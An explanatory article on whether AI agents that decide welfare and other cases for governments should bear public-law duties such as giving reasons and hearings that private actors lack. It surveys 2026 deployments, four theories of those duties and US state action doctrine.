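# Whether AI agents acting for governments should carry public-law duties that private actors lack

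## Public-law duties, private freedom and AI agents in government

A public-law duty is a legal duty that binds a body because it exercises governmental power. The four that matter most when a government makes a decision about a person usually require it to give notice and a hearing, treat like cases alike, give reasons, and avoid arbitrary decisions. Private people and companies often have none of these duties. Governments have begun to give casework to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and take actions, such as opening a case or stopping a payment, with little or no human direction. This raises the questions of whether such an agent should meet the government's standard or the private one, and who is accountable when it falls short.

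Suppose a charity and a city welfare office both make small one-off hardship payments to people who cannot cover their rent or a heating bill. Both use the same AI agent, built by a private company. A tenant two months behind on her rent applies to each. The agent reads her bank statements, counts a recent deposit as income, and refuses both applications. She receives two letters, each stating only that her application was unsuccessful.

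The charity has probably done nothing unlawful, because nobody has a legal right to a gift. The people who run a charity must act honestly and spend its money on its stated purposes. A regulator or a government law officer can enforce those duties, but a disappointed applicant usually cannot. In 1851 an English court held in the case of Beloved Wilkes' Charity that trustees who use their judgment honestly need not explain their choice. The charity can be as curt as it likes, within certain limits. For example, it generally cannot refuse the tenant because of her race, and European data protection law restricts wholly automated decisions with serious effects, whoever makes them.

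The city has probably broken the law. Administrative law in most democracies requires officials to give reasons for consequential decisions and to communicate them to the people affected, as Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*. This is uncertain because legislators often give an office discretion over hardship payments, meaning the legal power to choose between outcomes that the rules leave open. Some legal systems also have no general duty to explain every decision, including English law, though statutes and courts there impose the duty in many settings. An English court might find that the city didn't have to give reasons but still rule against it because the tenant never got a chance to explain the deposit.

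### The duties and the private standard

Public law governs how the state deals with people and how its own bodies work. Private law covers dealings among people and companies, such as contracts and injuries. Administrative law is the part of public law that governs how agencies, officials and local authorities make rules and decide cases. Courts enforce it mainly through judicial review, which checks whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it decided well. A judge cannot order the city to pay the tenant just because the judge would have paid her. If the city reached its refusal unfairly, the judge can cancel it and send the case back, but the city may refuse her again if it follows a proper process.

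Applied to the tenant, the four duties come to this:

- Due process is the duty to give a person notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker before or after a serious loss. Lawyers in Commonwealth countries call it procedural fairness or natural justice. Here it might mean telling her that the deposit counts against her and letting her answer.
- Equal treatment is the duty to treat like cases alike. If the city ignored the same kind of deposit in her neighbour's file, it needs a relevant difference between the two.
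- The duty to give reasons requires the city to tell her why it refused, in enough detail that she could contest the refusal.
- The duty to avoid arbitrary decisions requires a lawful ground and relevant facts behind each outcome. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts from averaged income figures, is the best-known automated failure on this point.

The charity works under private permissibility, the ordinary standard for private actors, who may do whatever no law forbids and need not justify it. A public office usually needs a legal power for what it does. Many charities explain their refusals anyway, and Rystrøm and colleagues accept that private institutions may share some public values. But a refused applicant could not go to court to make the charity explain its decision.

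The two offices use identical software, but only the city has these duties. A city clerk who sent the same one-line letter would have breached them too. The software affects how easily the city can comply and how easily anyone can find out whether it did.

### Three generations of automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes wholly or mainly by itself. Rystrøm and colleagues sort the systems that governments use into five technical classes, which they separate wherever a technical difference changes what officials or citizens can do, such as whether a person can contest a decision. For public-law purposes, these five classes reduce to three generations.

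The earliest automated systems apply fixed rules written by programmers. Rystrøm and colleagues give the benefit platforms of Florida, Texas and California as examples, and trace the failures of such systems mostly to incorrectly coded rules. If the city used a system like this, it might refuse anyone whose income passed a set figure in the last three months, and an expert could find the line of code that led to the tenant's refusal. This helps judicial review, but less than it might seem to, because thousands of rules can interact in ways that no human can follow, and a readable rule can still discriminate. For example, a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment looks neutral, but it can exclude women who have been on maternity leave.

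In the next generation of systems, a model learns a rule from past cases and produces a statistical risk score. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a logistic regression, a fairly simple formula whose weights auditors can inspect. Even experts struggle to inspect more complex models, and explanations of those models' outputs are approximations made afterwards. If the city relied on a score, its answer to the tenant's "why?" would be that her file resembles other files, which is a weaker reason than her failure to meet a rule.

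AI agents built on language models are the newest kind. A language model is a system trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next, which developers then adapt to many tasks. By itself it only answers. That can do harm enough: New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly suggested to business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. An agent is a model of this kind with access to files, databases and other software, running in a loop in which it takes a step, looks at the result and picks the next step. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), in *Governing with agentic AI*, describes a person who sets the goal and the boundaries and no longer directs each step. (The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies; the group's members write there in their own name.)

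The tenant's case shows what is new about the city's agent. The agent opens her application, pulls her bank statements, finds the deposit and classes it as income without asking her about it. It then writes the refusal, sends it and closes the case. Only the refusal looks like a decision, but classing the deposit as income had already settled the outcome. A fixed-rule system would have applied a written definition of income at that point, which the city could publish and a court could read. A caseworker using a risk score would still have had to open the file herself. The agent made its own judgment about what counted as income and acted on it in the same run. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a shift from single outputs, which an office can check for correctness afterwards, to whole processes, which it has to monitor and interrupt while they run. They add that responsibility is harder to assign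 when there is no single moment of decision.

The missing reasons in the refusal letter are a separate difficulty. A language model can write a fluent explanation on request, but the explanation may not reflect what actually produced the outcome, and its fluency can make it persuasive when it is wrong. However, an agent can log every file it opens and every step it takes, which few caseworkers do, so its actions may be easier to check than a human's, though its reasons may be harder to check. The *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) from the Urban Institute, a US think tank, makes an accessible audit trail one of four principles for state and local agencies that build agents.

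It is also unclear how well agents do this work. Models have improved very quickly, but Rystrøm and colleagues wrote in mid-2026 that no existing evaluation accurately measures how agents perform on administrative tasks, and that it is hard to predict which tasks agents will fail.

### What governments use agents for in late 2026

The same software can assist, recommend or decide. It assists when it helps an applicant or an official complete a task without assessing what the outcome should be. It recommends when it gives an official an assessment of the case and the official then chooses. It decides when its output takes effect unless somebody steps in. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for the US body that advises federal agencies on procedure, Karanicolas (2024) attributes the legal difficulty to the change from complementing officials' judgment to replacing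 it, rather than to anything about the technology.

The clearest examples of AI agents in government are those that assist people. In January 2026 Anthropic announced an agent for GOV.UK, the British government's website, which is meant to guide people through government processes as well as answer their questions. According to Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool*, it will start with jobseekers and be optional, with a pilot due later in the year. Estonia is upgrading its chatbot Bürokratt so that it can query public databases by itself and eventually coordinate the agents of different agencies. Such assistance is mostly harmless, but a person who misses a deadline because of an assistant's advice loses the same money as someone whose claim the office refused.

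American food aid programs commonly use tools that make recommendations, though these are closer to risk scores than to agents. Michigan's system checks cases for errors before approval, and Nevada's gives each suspected error a risk score so that caseworkers can start with the most likely ones. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the Michigan tool made 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in possible payment errors, an average of less than $9 per review. Michigan officials insist that a human specialist remains responsible for every eligibility decision. They have not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case, though the state's earlier unemployment system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud.

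States' financial incentives deserve as much attention as the software they use. A new federal law will require most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more to pay up to 15% of benefit costs. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. This rate includes overpayments and underpayments but not wrongful denials of eligible people, which the government measures separately. A state can therefore lower its error rate while its caseworkers, prompted by software, turn away people who qualify.

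Examples of machines making government decisions are fewer and less clear. Kansas's labour department has automated "auto-adjudication" and left the cases that need judgment to its staff, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). "Auto-adjudication" could mean anything from applying fixed rules to using an agent. USDA, the federal department that oversees food aid, requires states to notify it of a "substantial increased reliance on automated systems" for work that civil servants used to do. This requirement does not settle whether the change is lawful.

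The largest plan is in the United Arab Emirates. In the spring of 2026 its cabinet approved the first list of federal services to move to agents, covering citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The aim is to move half of all federal services and operations within two years and train 80,000 employees in the process. Middle East AI News' *PM reviews UAE government's Agentic AI project progress* describes the intended systems as able to make decisions independently. Practice seems to lag behind this. In August more than 100 officials attended a workshop to launch the project's strategic track, where the slogan was "Human leads, AI enables", as ANI (2026) reported in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*. Two of the emirates also have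 their own plans. Dubai will assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026), and Abu Dhabi is spending $3.5 billion to automate routine government tasks, as Rashid (2026) describes in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*. These plans have dates and budgets, but so far they provide little information about how agents treat applicants.

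The United States has the most detailed official count of government AI uses. Its federal inventory, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The inventory includes summarisers, predictive models and chatbots, so the total is not a count of agents. Growth figures depend on the 2024 total used for comparison. Global Government Forum reports a 105% rise from 1,757, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%, which implies a 2024 total of more than 2,100.

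The inventory distinguishes systems that recommend from systems that decide. Until 2025, agencies had to flag a system that affected rights or safety if it controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome. The current test covers "high-impact" systems that serve as the "principal basis" for an outcome, and 445 uses met it. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the flagged group, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For over half of the 32, the agency said the system was not the principal basis for a decision.

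That explanation may be true in each case, but an agency can give it about almost any system in which an official clicks "approve" at the end. Karanicolas warns that human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful, and a caseworker with hundreds of files and a confidently worded draft in each may review very little. On paper, the high-impact flag matters because agencies must report testing, monitoring and appeal processes for systems that carry it. Brookings found some of the required information missing for more than 85% of those in use. Officials disagree about the future role of human reviewers. In July, managers at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that AI would not replace human claims processors (Robles 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). In October, an IT official at USDA called keeping a human in the loop "untenable", according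 to the headline of Will (2026), *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*.

### Three questions in one

Asking whether the city's agent should carry duties that the charity's agent does not runs together three questions, and people who disagree about the answer are often disagreeing about different ones:

1. Which conduct counts as the government's?
2. Who bears the duty?
3. What does each duty require?

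The question of conduct looks easy in the original example because one office is public and the other is private. Suppose the city closes its hardship desk and pays the charity to hand out the city's money, using the same agent and the same one-line letters. A private body has then refused the tenant public money. Such arrangements are common. Among systems in full use whose developer is recorded in the US inventory, contractors helped develop 72%. Claimants will have agents too. If the tenant uses her own agent to file the claim, that agent acts for a private person and owes her neighbour nothing, even though it may run on the same model as the city's.

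Attributing the refusal to the city does not settle who has to answer for it. Rystrøm and colleagues list the candidates that scholars discuss: the official who relied on the system, the agency that deployed it and the vendor that built it. Some would add the agent itself, at least in the sense that its developers should build it to respect the duties. Estonia plans to give AI agents digital identities so that the state can track their decisions, according to Aldane's *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities*. A court could use such identities to find out which agent refused the tenant, but it would still have to decide whom to hold responsible.

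Lawmakers and judges developed public-law duties with human officials in mind, and the requirements may not all carry over to software in the same way. An agent that applies one reading of "income" to every tenant's file might treat like cases alike more reliably than forty caseworkers would. But it could do so by refusing every tenant with an unexplained deposit, and the city would still owe each of them a reason and a chance to explain, for example, that the money was a loan from a sister.

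## Why governments may owe more than private actors

If a city must hear a tenant out and a charity need not, the difference needs a justification. Legal and political theorists offer four main ones: people cannot escape a government's decisions, officials have only the powers that law gives them, officials act in everyone's name, and a government holds its powers in trust for the people under it. Private companies can share some of these features. Whether it matters that an AI agent rather than a clerk made the decision depends on the justification.

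### Coercion and no exit

1. A government can impose its decisions on people by law, and they usually cannot go to a competitor.
2. The chance to leave protects people from careless or unfair treatment, because a business that treats its customers badly loses them.
3. Anyone with power over people who cannot leave owes them some other protection, such as a hearing and a reason.
4. Governments therefore owe these protections, and most private actors do not.

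The usual terms for this come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain to it (voice). When people cannot leave, a hearing gives them a legal right to voice.

Premise 1 combines coercion with lack of exit, but one often occurs without the other. When the city refuses the tenant a hardship payment, it doesn't coerce her, but she has nowhere else to apply. Only one office runs the city's scheme, and to reach another she would have to move house, which people two months behind on their rent can rarely afford. The money comes from compulsory taxes, but that is a reason for the city to answer to taxpayers, and she is complaining as an applicant. It therefore seems better to drop coercion and rely on lack of exit. The argument then covers benefits as well as arrests, and it excludes the city's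 purchase of printer paper, which coerces nobody and leaves the stationer free to sell to someone else.

Private people also use force. Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, notes that landowners may repel trespassers, shopkeepers may briefly detain suspected thieves, and anyone may defend themselves. These powers are narrow and courts review their use afterwards, so they only slightly weaken the claim that government coerces more than private actors do.

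Private monopolies are a bigger problem. The tenant cannot change her water company, and if only one charity in town pays heating bills, she can't really leave that either. In *Allnutt v Inglis* (1810), English judges held that a dock company with the only licensed warehouses for certain imported wines had to accept goods at a reasonable price, although an ordinary warehouse owner could charge what he liked. So premise 3 is plausible, but it applies to anyone without alternatives, and government is only the most common reason people lack them.

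The argument doesn't depend on who or what makes the decision. The tenant is as stuck with an agent's refusal as with a clerk's, and AI agents may make exit harder. Both places she applied to ran the same agent, so both refused her for the same reason. (Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman see this kind of repetition, where one faulty rule shuts a person out everywhere, as the main harm of arbitrary algorithms.)

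### Conferred power

1. A public body has only the powers that law gives it, while a private person may do anything that law does not forbid.
2. Lawmakers give each power for a purpose.
3. A public body that uses a power for some other purpose acts unlawfully.
4. A public body must therefore be able to show a legal ground for what it does, and a private person need not.

The English case *ex parte Fewings* contains the classic statement of the rule that public bodies, unlike private people, need a legal basis for whatever they do. In August 1993 Somerset County Council banned hunting on 148 acres of its land, where the Quantock Staghounds had hunted deer since 1917, mainly because councillors thought the hunt cruel, according to the case note *Case precedent*. The hunters sued, and Mr Justice Laws held that for public bodies any "action to be taken must be justified by positive law" (quoted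 in Mortimer 2012, *Is positive authorisation in law necessary for lawful public body action?*). The statute governing the land let the council manage it for the benefit of the council's area, and Laws decided that moral disgust at hunting was not a ground the council could use. The Court of Appeal also ruled against the council in 1995, on the narrower basis that the councillors had never considered what the statute was for.

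A private landowner soon did much the same thing. In 1997 the National Trust, a large conservation charity, banned stag hunting on its land within days of receiving a scientific report on the suffering of hunted deer. The Quantock Staghounds were again among the challengers, as Estates Gazette records, but this time the ban stayed. The judge called the "speed and secrecy" of the decision a serious error of judgment, according to The Independent's *Hunters scent blood over stag ban*, but the hunters lost because they had used the wrong procedure. Maitland Chambers' *Scott v The National Trust (1997)* explains that a challenge to a charity needed the Charity Commissioners' permission, which the hunters did not have. The contrast with Somerset therefore mostly shows that outsiders have a much harder time getting a charity's decision in front of a judge.

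Even English judges disagree about Premise 1. In *Malone* (1979) the police had tapped a man's telephone with the help of the Post Office, which ran the exchange. No law authorised the tapping, but the judge held that it was lawful because none prohibited it. Mortimer defends that approach for central government departments and the police, which statute did not create or did not wholly define. He argues that they have a "residual freedom" to act as long as they break no law and infringe nobody's rights. New Zealand's chief justice took the opposite view in a 2011 case about covert police cameras.

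*Malone* is a poor argument for residual freedom. In 1984 the European Court of Human Rights found that tapping Malone's phone had violated his right to private life, because English law did not make clear when the police could do it. In any case, Mortimer accepts that a body created by statute has only the powers its statute gives it, and most welfare agencies are created by statute.

A change in English law is a bigger problem for the argument. Since 2012 the Localism Act has given English councils the power to do anything that individuals generally may do. If all public-law duties came from conferred power, those councils should now be almost as free as the charity. But courts still quash their decisions for unfairness or irrationality, so the duties to act fairly and rationally must have another source.

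Premise 2 is safer. Gatenby says in *Challenging statutory discretion* that statutory discretion is probably never unfettered, even where a statute says only that an authority "may" act. The House of Lords went further in *Julius v Bishop of Oxford* (1880), accepting that a power given for particular people's benefit may come with a duty to use it when they ask. Company directors and charity trustees also have limited powers that they must use for proper purposes, but they owe that duty to the company or the charity's purposes, so a refused applicant can rarely rely on it.

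This argument creates a new difficulty when an AI agent decides. Suppose the statute gives the city's director of welfare the power to refuse hardship payments. If the agent refuses the tenant and the director never sees her file, a court may conclude that nobody with the power used it. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, argues that public-law doctrines assume a decision-maker who can understand complicated legal texts and respond to changing circumstances. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds a constitutional doubt about Australia, whose constitution assumes that people will exercise the powers it distributes. In either case, using an agent doesn't give the city a private person's freedom, and the refusal may have no legal force.

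*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes a more fundamental claim, that the power of autonomous AI neither derives from law nor gets its authority through it. That may be a fair description of the influence some AI companies have, but it fits the city's agent poorly. The agent can close a file only because the city gave it access, and its refusals bind people only because a statute makes the city's decisions binding.

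The obvious fix is a statute that authorises decisions by machine. Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* recommends this as a start, and expects that systems will eventually allocate resources so well that officials who step in will make the results worse. It proposes that public law then focus less on who took a decision and more on whether the office bought and tested the system properly. The conferred-power argument is therefore a weak safeguard, because a statute authorising machine decisions would fully satisfy it even if the procedure were bad.

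### Acting in everyone's name

1. People are one another's equals, so nobody may settle another person's rights and duties on private judgment alone.
2. A decision that settles someone's rights is therefore legitimate only if the decision-maker acts in the name of everyone it binds.
3. Only members of the right kind of public institution can act in everyone's name.
4. Public decisions must therefore meet conditions that private decisions need not.

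This argument grew out of the debate on privatization. The legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel developed one version in the articles *The Case Against Privatization* (2013) and *Against Privatization as Such* (2015) and the book *Reclaiming the Public* (2024). They hold that a private prison guard who follows every instruction still isn't carrying out the state's punishment, because orders always leave gaps and the guard fills them from a private point of view. Officials can fill the gaps from the public's point of view as long as they belong to a "community of practice", a body of officials who work out together what the public interest requires, and elected politicians can step in and redirect that community.

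The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli gives a stricter version in *The Privatized State* (2020). As Volokh summarises her account, an agent acts in someone's name only if that person validly authorised the act, the act falls within that authorisation, and the agent acts intentionally and for reasons the role permits. Her main example is WorkOpts, a company that ran welfare services for American states. Its contracts required it to serve 1,200 people a year and place at least 10% of them in jobs, while its parent company wanted an 8% profit. Caseworkers ended up spending drastically less time with each person. WorkOpts met its contracts on paper, but Cordelli denies that it acted in the government's name, because a government official may not treat a company's profit as a reason when deciding how to help someone.

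The two versions treat the tenant's case differently. Dorfman and Harel's clearest examples of things that only a state can do are criminal punishment and war. In their view, privatizing other services loses some public responsibility, but the benefits may outweigh that loss. Cordelli's version covers any decision that changes a person's rights or duties, so a refusal of public money probably counts.

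Volokh, who rejects both versions, doubts that anyone can act in the name of millions of people who disagree. A friend who studies your tastes before buying you a present is acting for you, but you still did not choose the present. Dorfman and Harel reply that an institution need only be representative enough, and that people who disagree about results can still share a procedure. This is reasonable, but it makes acting in everyone's name a matter of degree, and some private bodies might then be more representative than some public ones.

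Volokh's point about independent agencies is harder to answer. Election commissions and financial regulators exercise public power, and lawmakers deliberately shield them from politicians. Dorfman and Harel accept these bodies as public because the public can revoke their independence whenever that independence serves it badly, whereas a contractor has a right to its independence until the contract ends. But a government can write a contract that it may cancel at any time, while changing an agency's independence takes a new statute. The difference seems too small to support their whole theory.

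This argument depends more than the other three on who or what acts. Dorfman and Harel's chapter *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) concludes that decisions by AI algorithms cannot count as public decisions. They think a decision made in our name must be transparent and open to participation and challenge, and that algorithms often fail these conditions for structural reasons that better technology will not remove. Frost reaches a similar view in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), using the idea of a community of practice. She argues that officials learn what the public wants by arguing with one another and with the people they serve, and that machine learning inevitably reduces this exchange.

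"Often" is too weak to support "structural". A council could publish its agent's instructions, debate them in open session and let applicants question the results, and it's not obvious which of the three conditions would then fail. Cordelli's intention condition looks harder to meet, since it's unclear whether an AI agent intends anything. But traffic lights don't intend anything either, and people don't regard a red light as an act of private power, because officials chose the timings. The comparison works for an agent that applies the city's written definition of income, but not for one that works out for itself that a deposit counts as income, because no official decided that question.

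If the argument succeeds against AI agents, it implies that a government's agent should not settle people's rights at all, however fair its procedure, rather than that it should have stricter duties than a private agent.

### The state as fiduciary

A fiduciary is someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Trustees and guardians are the usual examples. The legal theorists Evan Criddle, in *Fiduciary Foundations of Administrative Law* (2006), and Evan Fox-Decent, in *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011), apply the idea to government, and they extended it to international law together in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

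1. Anyone who holds discretionary power over the interests of people who cannot exercise that power themselves must use it on their behalf.
2. A government holds this kind of power over everyone subject to it, since private people may not tax, punish or award public benefits.
3. A government has many beneficiaries whose interests conflict, so it shows loyalty to them by treating each one fairly and reasonably.
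4. Governments therefore owe everyone subject to their power duties of fairness and reasonableness.

Parents owe duties to children who never agreed to be born, and Fox-Decent and Criddle similarly argue that the state's duties do not depend on consent. This gives their account an advantage over theories of a social contract that no living person signed.

Seth Davis attacks premise 3 in *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government* (2014). A court can tell whether a guardian has served a child, but a welfare office with a fixed budget cannot be loyal to the tenant without being less loyal to the next applicant. Defenders can point to pension trustees, who also divide one fund among people with opposed interests and must treat them even-handedly. This seems a good answer on equal treatment, but it helps less in deciding how large the fund should be or whether heating matters more than rent,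 which are political choices.

The charity illustrates another problem. Its trustees are fiduciaries in the strict legal sense, yet the rule from *Beloved Wilkes' Charity* lets them keep their reasons to themselves. They can also usually exercise a discretion without first hearing the people it affects. So being a fiduciary does not by itself create a duty to give reasons or a hearing. Fox-Decent and Criddle could reply that a state has far more power than a trustee and that its beneficiaries can't get away from it. That's true, but then much of the argument for these duties rests on the lack of exit.

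The fiduciary argument still applies fairly well when governments use AI agents, because the duty belongs to whoever holds the power. A trustee who hands the accounts to software is still a trustee. An agent without motives can't be disloyal the way a bribed official can, but it can still serve the wrong interests. For example, a state might tune its agent to refuse every doubtful claim to avoid federal penalties for payment errors. Each refusal might look defensible on its own, but the state would be using its power to benefit itself at the applicants' expense.

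### Private power and two remedies

Some companies have more power over people's lives than a city hardship desk does. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, writes that AI systems already govern, since they rank speech, filter applicants and triage claims, and that private companies run many of them. A marketplace can end a trader's business in an afternoon by closing her account. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists market competition as one source of legitimacy for companies' power, but a company without serious competitors cannot rely on it. If power over people justifies public-law duties, it seems odd to impose them on a village council but not on a global platform.

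This objection is a reason for some private actors to do more, and critics propose two ways to bring that about. It doesn't justify governments doing less.

One option is to hold private actors to the public standard. Volokh favours this for government contractors, arguing that if they lack public-law duties, the government can impose those duties by contract or statute. American courts already give prisoners in private prisons the same constitutional rights as prisoners in public ones. Cordelli objects that strict duties would defeat the purpose of privatization, which is to save money and gain flexibility. Cordelli also argues that firms would refuse the contracts or lose their independence by accepting them, and that a firm that met every condition would in effect be public. Volokh replies that governments privatize for many reasons, that they can learn what firms will accept by asking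 for bids, and that a firm that takes the money on those terms is using its freedom. He answers the last objection with an imaginary company, Rent-a-Bureaucrat, which trains staff exactly as the civil service does and hires them out to agencies that control everything they do. Cordelli would call this public provision, even though shareholders own the company.

On the duties, Volokh's argument seems stronger. If the city pays the charity to hand out its money and the contract requires notice, a hearing and reasons, the tenant can get the same procedure that the city would have given her. No procedure could settle Cordelli's worry about whose purposes guide the decision. But the contract is between the city and the charity, so the tenant may have to rely on the city to enforce it unless the contract or a statute gives her a right of her own.

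The case for public-law duties is weaker for private bodies that spend their own money. Volokh notes that a contractor has no prior freedom to run a government service, so conditions on that work don't reduce its freedom, but he concedes that regulating a wholly private industry may. A church fund, for example, may want to help its own members first. If every private refusal required a hearing and a reason, landlords, employers and people asked to lend their car would have to provide them too.

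The other remedy ties duties to power, whoever holds it. Seth Lazar takes this view, holding that whoever governs people through algorithms owes them explanations, whether or not it is a public body. Metzger (2003), in *Privatization as Delegation*, defends a limited version for the United States, arguing that constitutional limits should cover every exercise of government power, including a private company's control over who gets public benefits. The dock case went further, because the company owed customers a duty simply as the only one they could use. The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) mixes the two remedies. It requires hosting services of every size to give users reasons for removing their posts, but reserves its heaviest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

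Tying duties to power fits the reasons for having them much better, but it's harder to administer. Anyone can find out whether an office belongs to the city, but lawyers could argue at length over whether the only charity in town has enough power over the tenant to owe her a hearing, and she may need heating before they finish. A statute can reduce the problem by setting a threshold, as the EU did, though some powerful bodies will then fall just below it.

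The right remedy depends partly on which of the four arguments one accepts. The arguments from exit and fiduciary power concern what one party can do to another, and they extend naturally to powerful companies. The other two concern where authority comes from, and a company cannot acquire public authority by copying public procedures. Abiri gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. The board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta's power to make them.

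### Which argument supports which duty

| Argument | Due process | Equal treatment | Reasons | Avoiding arbitrary decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion and no exit | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Conferred power | Weak | Weak | Partial | Strong |
| Acting in everyone's name | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| The state as fiduciary | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong |

These ratings are judgments, and some are closer calls than others. Conferred power gives weak support to equal treatment because a statute can treat like cases differently, and an official who applies it faithfully stays within the power. It gives only partial support to a duty to give reasons, because an official could show a judge the legal ground for a decision without telling the applicant. But reasons also help a legislature see how an agency is using the power it was given. *(When) Should We Delegate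 AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) describes the standard problem of delegation, which is that agencies know more than the legislature and may want different things. The paper would ask AI systems for reasons too.

A government's claim to act in everyone's name strongly supports a duty of equal treatment, because a city that counts a deposit in one applicant's file and ignores it in another's can hardly claim to act in both their names. It only partly supports a duty to avoid arbitrary decisions, because an institution can be open and representative and still get the facts wrong.

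Two arguments strongly support each duty, so refuting one argument would not remove any of the duties. But when an AI agent makes the decision, the argument that governments act in everyone's name becomes a reason not to let the agent decide. If a city uses one anyway, the tenant's claims to a hearing and a reason rest mainly on her having nowhere else to go. Those duties are also the hardest to confine to governments, because she has no alternative to the water company either.

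## When an AI agent counts as acting for the government

When American courts decide whether a private company acted for the state, they give more weight to who made the decision than to whether the customer could go elsewhere. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private electricity company cut off Catherine Jackson's power without the notice and hearing that she said the Constitution guaranteed her. The company had a near-monopoly where she lived, and Pennsylvania licensed and regulated it. The Supreme Court still held that she had no constitutional claim, because the company's decision was not the state's.

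Under the state action doctrine, constitutional limits apply to conduct that US law attributes to government. The doctrine goes back to the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on racial discrimination in inns, theatres and public transport. The majority reasoned that the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees due process and equal protection, restrains states, not private businesses. Justice Harlan, dissenting alone, thought that railways and inns owed duties to the public and were in effect agents of the state. In 1964 Congress used its power over interstate commerce to ban much of the same discrimination, which shows that a statute can impose duties on private people even where the Constitution doesn't.

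People who sue usually rely on section 1983, a federal statute that covers violations of federal rights by anyone acting "under color of" state law. The statute can cover a private company if the company's conduct is fairly attributable to the state.

### Four tests

Judges use several overlapping tests for this, and Justice O'Connor complained in 1991 that the cases had "not been a model of consistency".

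The public function test covers private bodies that do something governments have traditionally and exclusively done. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), a shipbuilding company owned a whole town, and the Court held that the state could not punish a Jehovah's Witness for handing out leaflets there against the company's wishes. The word "exclusively" rules out most other candidates. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), New York City had chosen a nonprofit to run public access television channels, and the nonprofit suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it. Five of the nine justices held that this wasn't state action, since governments had never been the only ones to run such channels. They also listed administering insurance payments as a function that fails the test, which weakens the case for applying it to welfare software.

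Under the compulsion test, a private decision counts as the state's if the state forced it, or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the state's own. In *Peterson v. City of Greenville* (1963), for example, the Court threw out the trespass convictions of ten Black customers who had sat at a store's whites-only lunch counter, because a city ordinance required the store to segregate. The patients in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) did not meet the test. Committees of doctors at New York nursing homes had decided that some patients on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, needed less care and should be transferred, and the state adjusted their benefits to match. Regulations required these reviews, and the state supplied a form. But the doctors had applied their own professional standards, so the Court held that the state was not responsible for the transfers.

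Joint participation means that officials and a private party carry out the harmful act together. In *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil* (1982), a court clerk and a sheriff froze a man's property based only on his creditor's word, and the Court held that the creditor was a state actor. In *Flagg Bros. v. Brooks* (1978), the Court held that a warehouse was not a state actor when it threatened to sell a woman's belongings over an unpaid bill. A New York statute allowed the sale, but no official took part in it.

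Under the entwinement test, courts ask how far public officials run a private body, or how far that body runs part of the government. *Brentwood Academy* (2001) concerned a nominally private association that regulated school sports in Tennessee. The Court held that the Constitution bound it because 84% of its members were public schools, whose officials did almost all its work. Public funding alone is not enough. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), a private school got at least 90% of its budget from public funds, but the Court held that its decision to fire staff who had spoken out was still private.

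### Should AI vendors count?

In 2019 Crawford and Schultz, in *AI Systems as State Actors*, proposed applying the doctrine to companies that build AI systems for government decisions. Kate Crawford studies the social effects of AI, and Jason Schultz is a law professor. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Agencies buy systems that they can't explain or repair, and when people sue, the agencies plead ignorance.
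2. The vendors, who do understand the systems, have usually faced no constitutional liability, so some violations have no effective remedy.
3. A word processor is only a tool, but an AI system can supply the reasoning behind a decision.
4. A company that supplies the reasoning for a government decision is exercising government power, and courts should treat it as a state actor.

Crawford and Schultz rely mainly on *West v. Atkins* (1988). A private doctor worked part-time at a North Carolina prison hospital, and a prisoner accused him of treating a torn tendon inadequately. The Court held that the doctor was a state actor because the state owed its prisoners medical care and had hired him to provide it. A company selling the hospital an X-ray machine would not have been a state actor. They think a vendor whose software helps decide who gets benefits is closer to the doctor.

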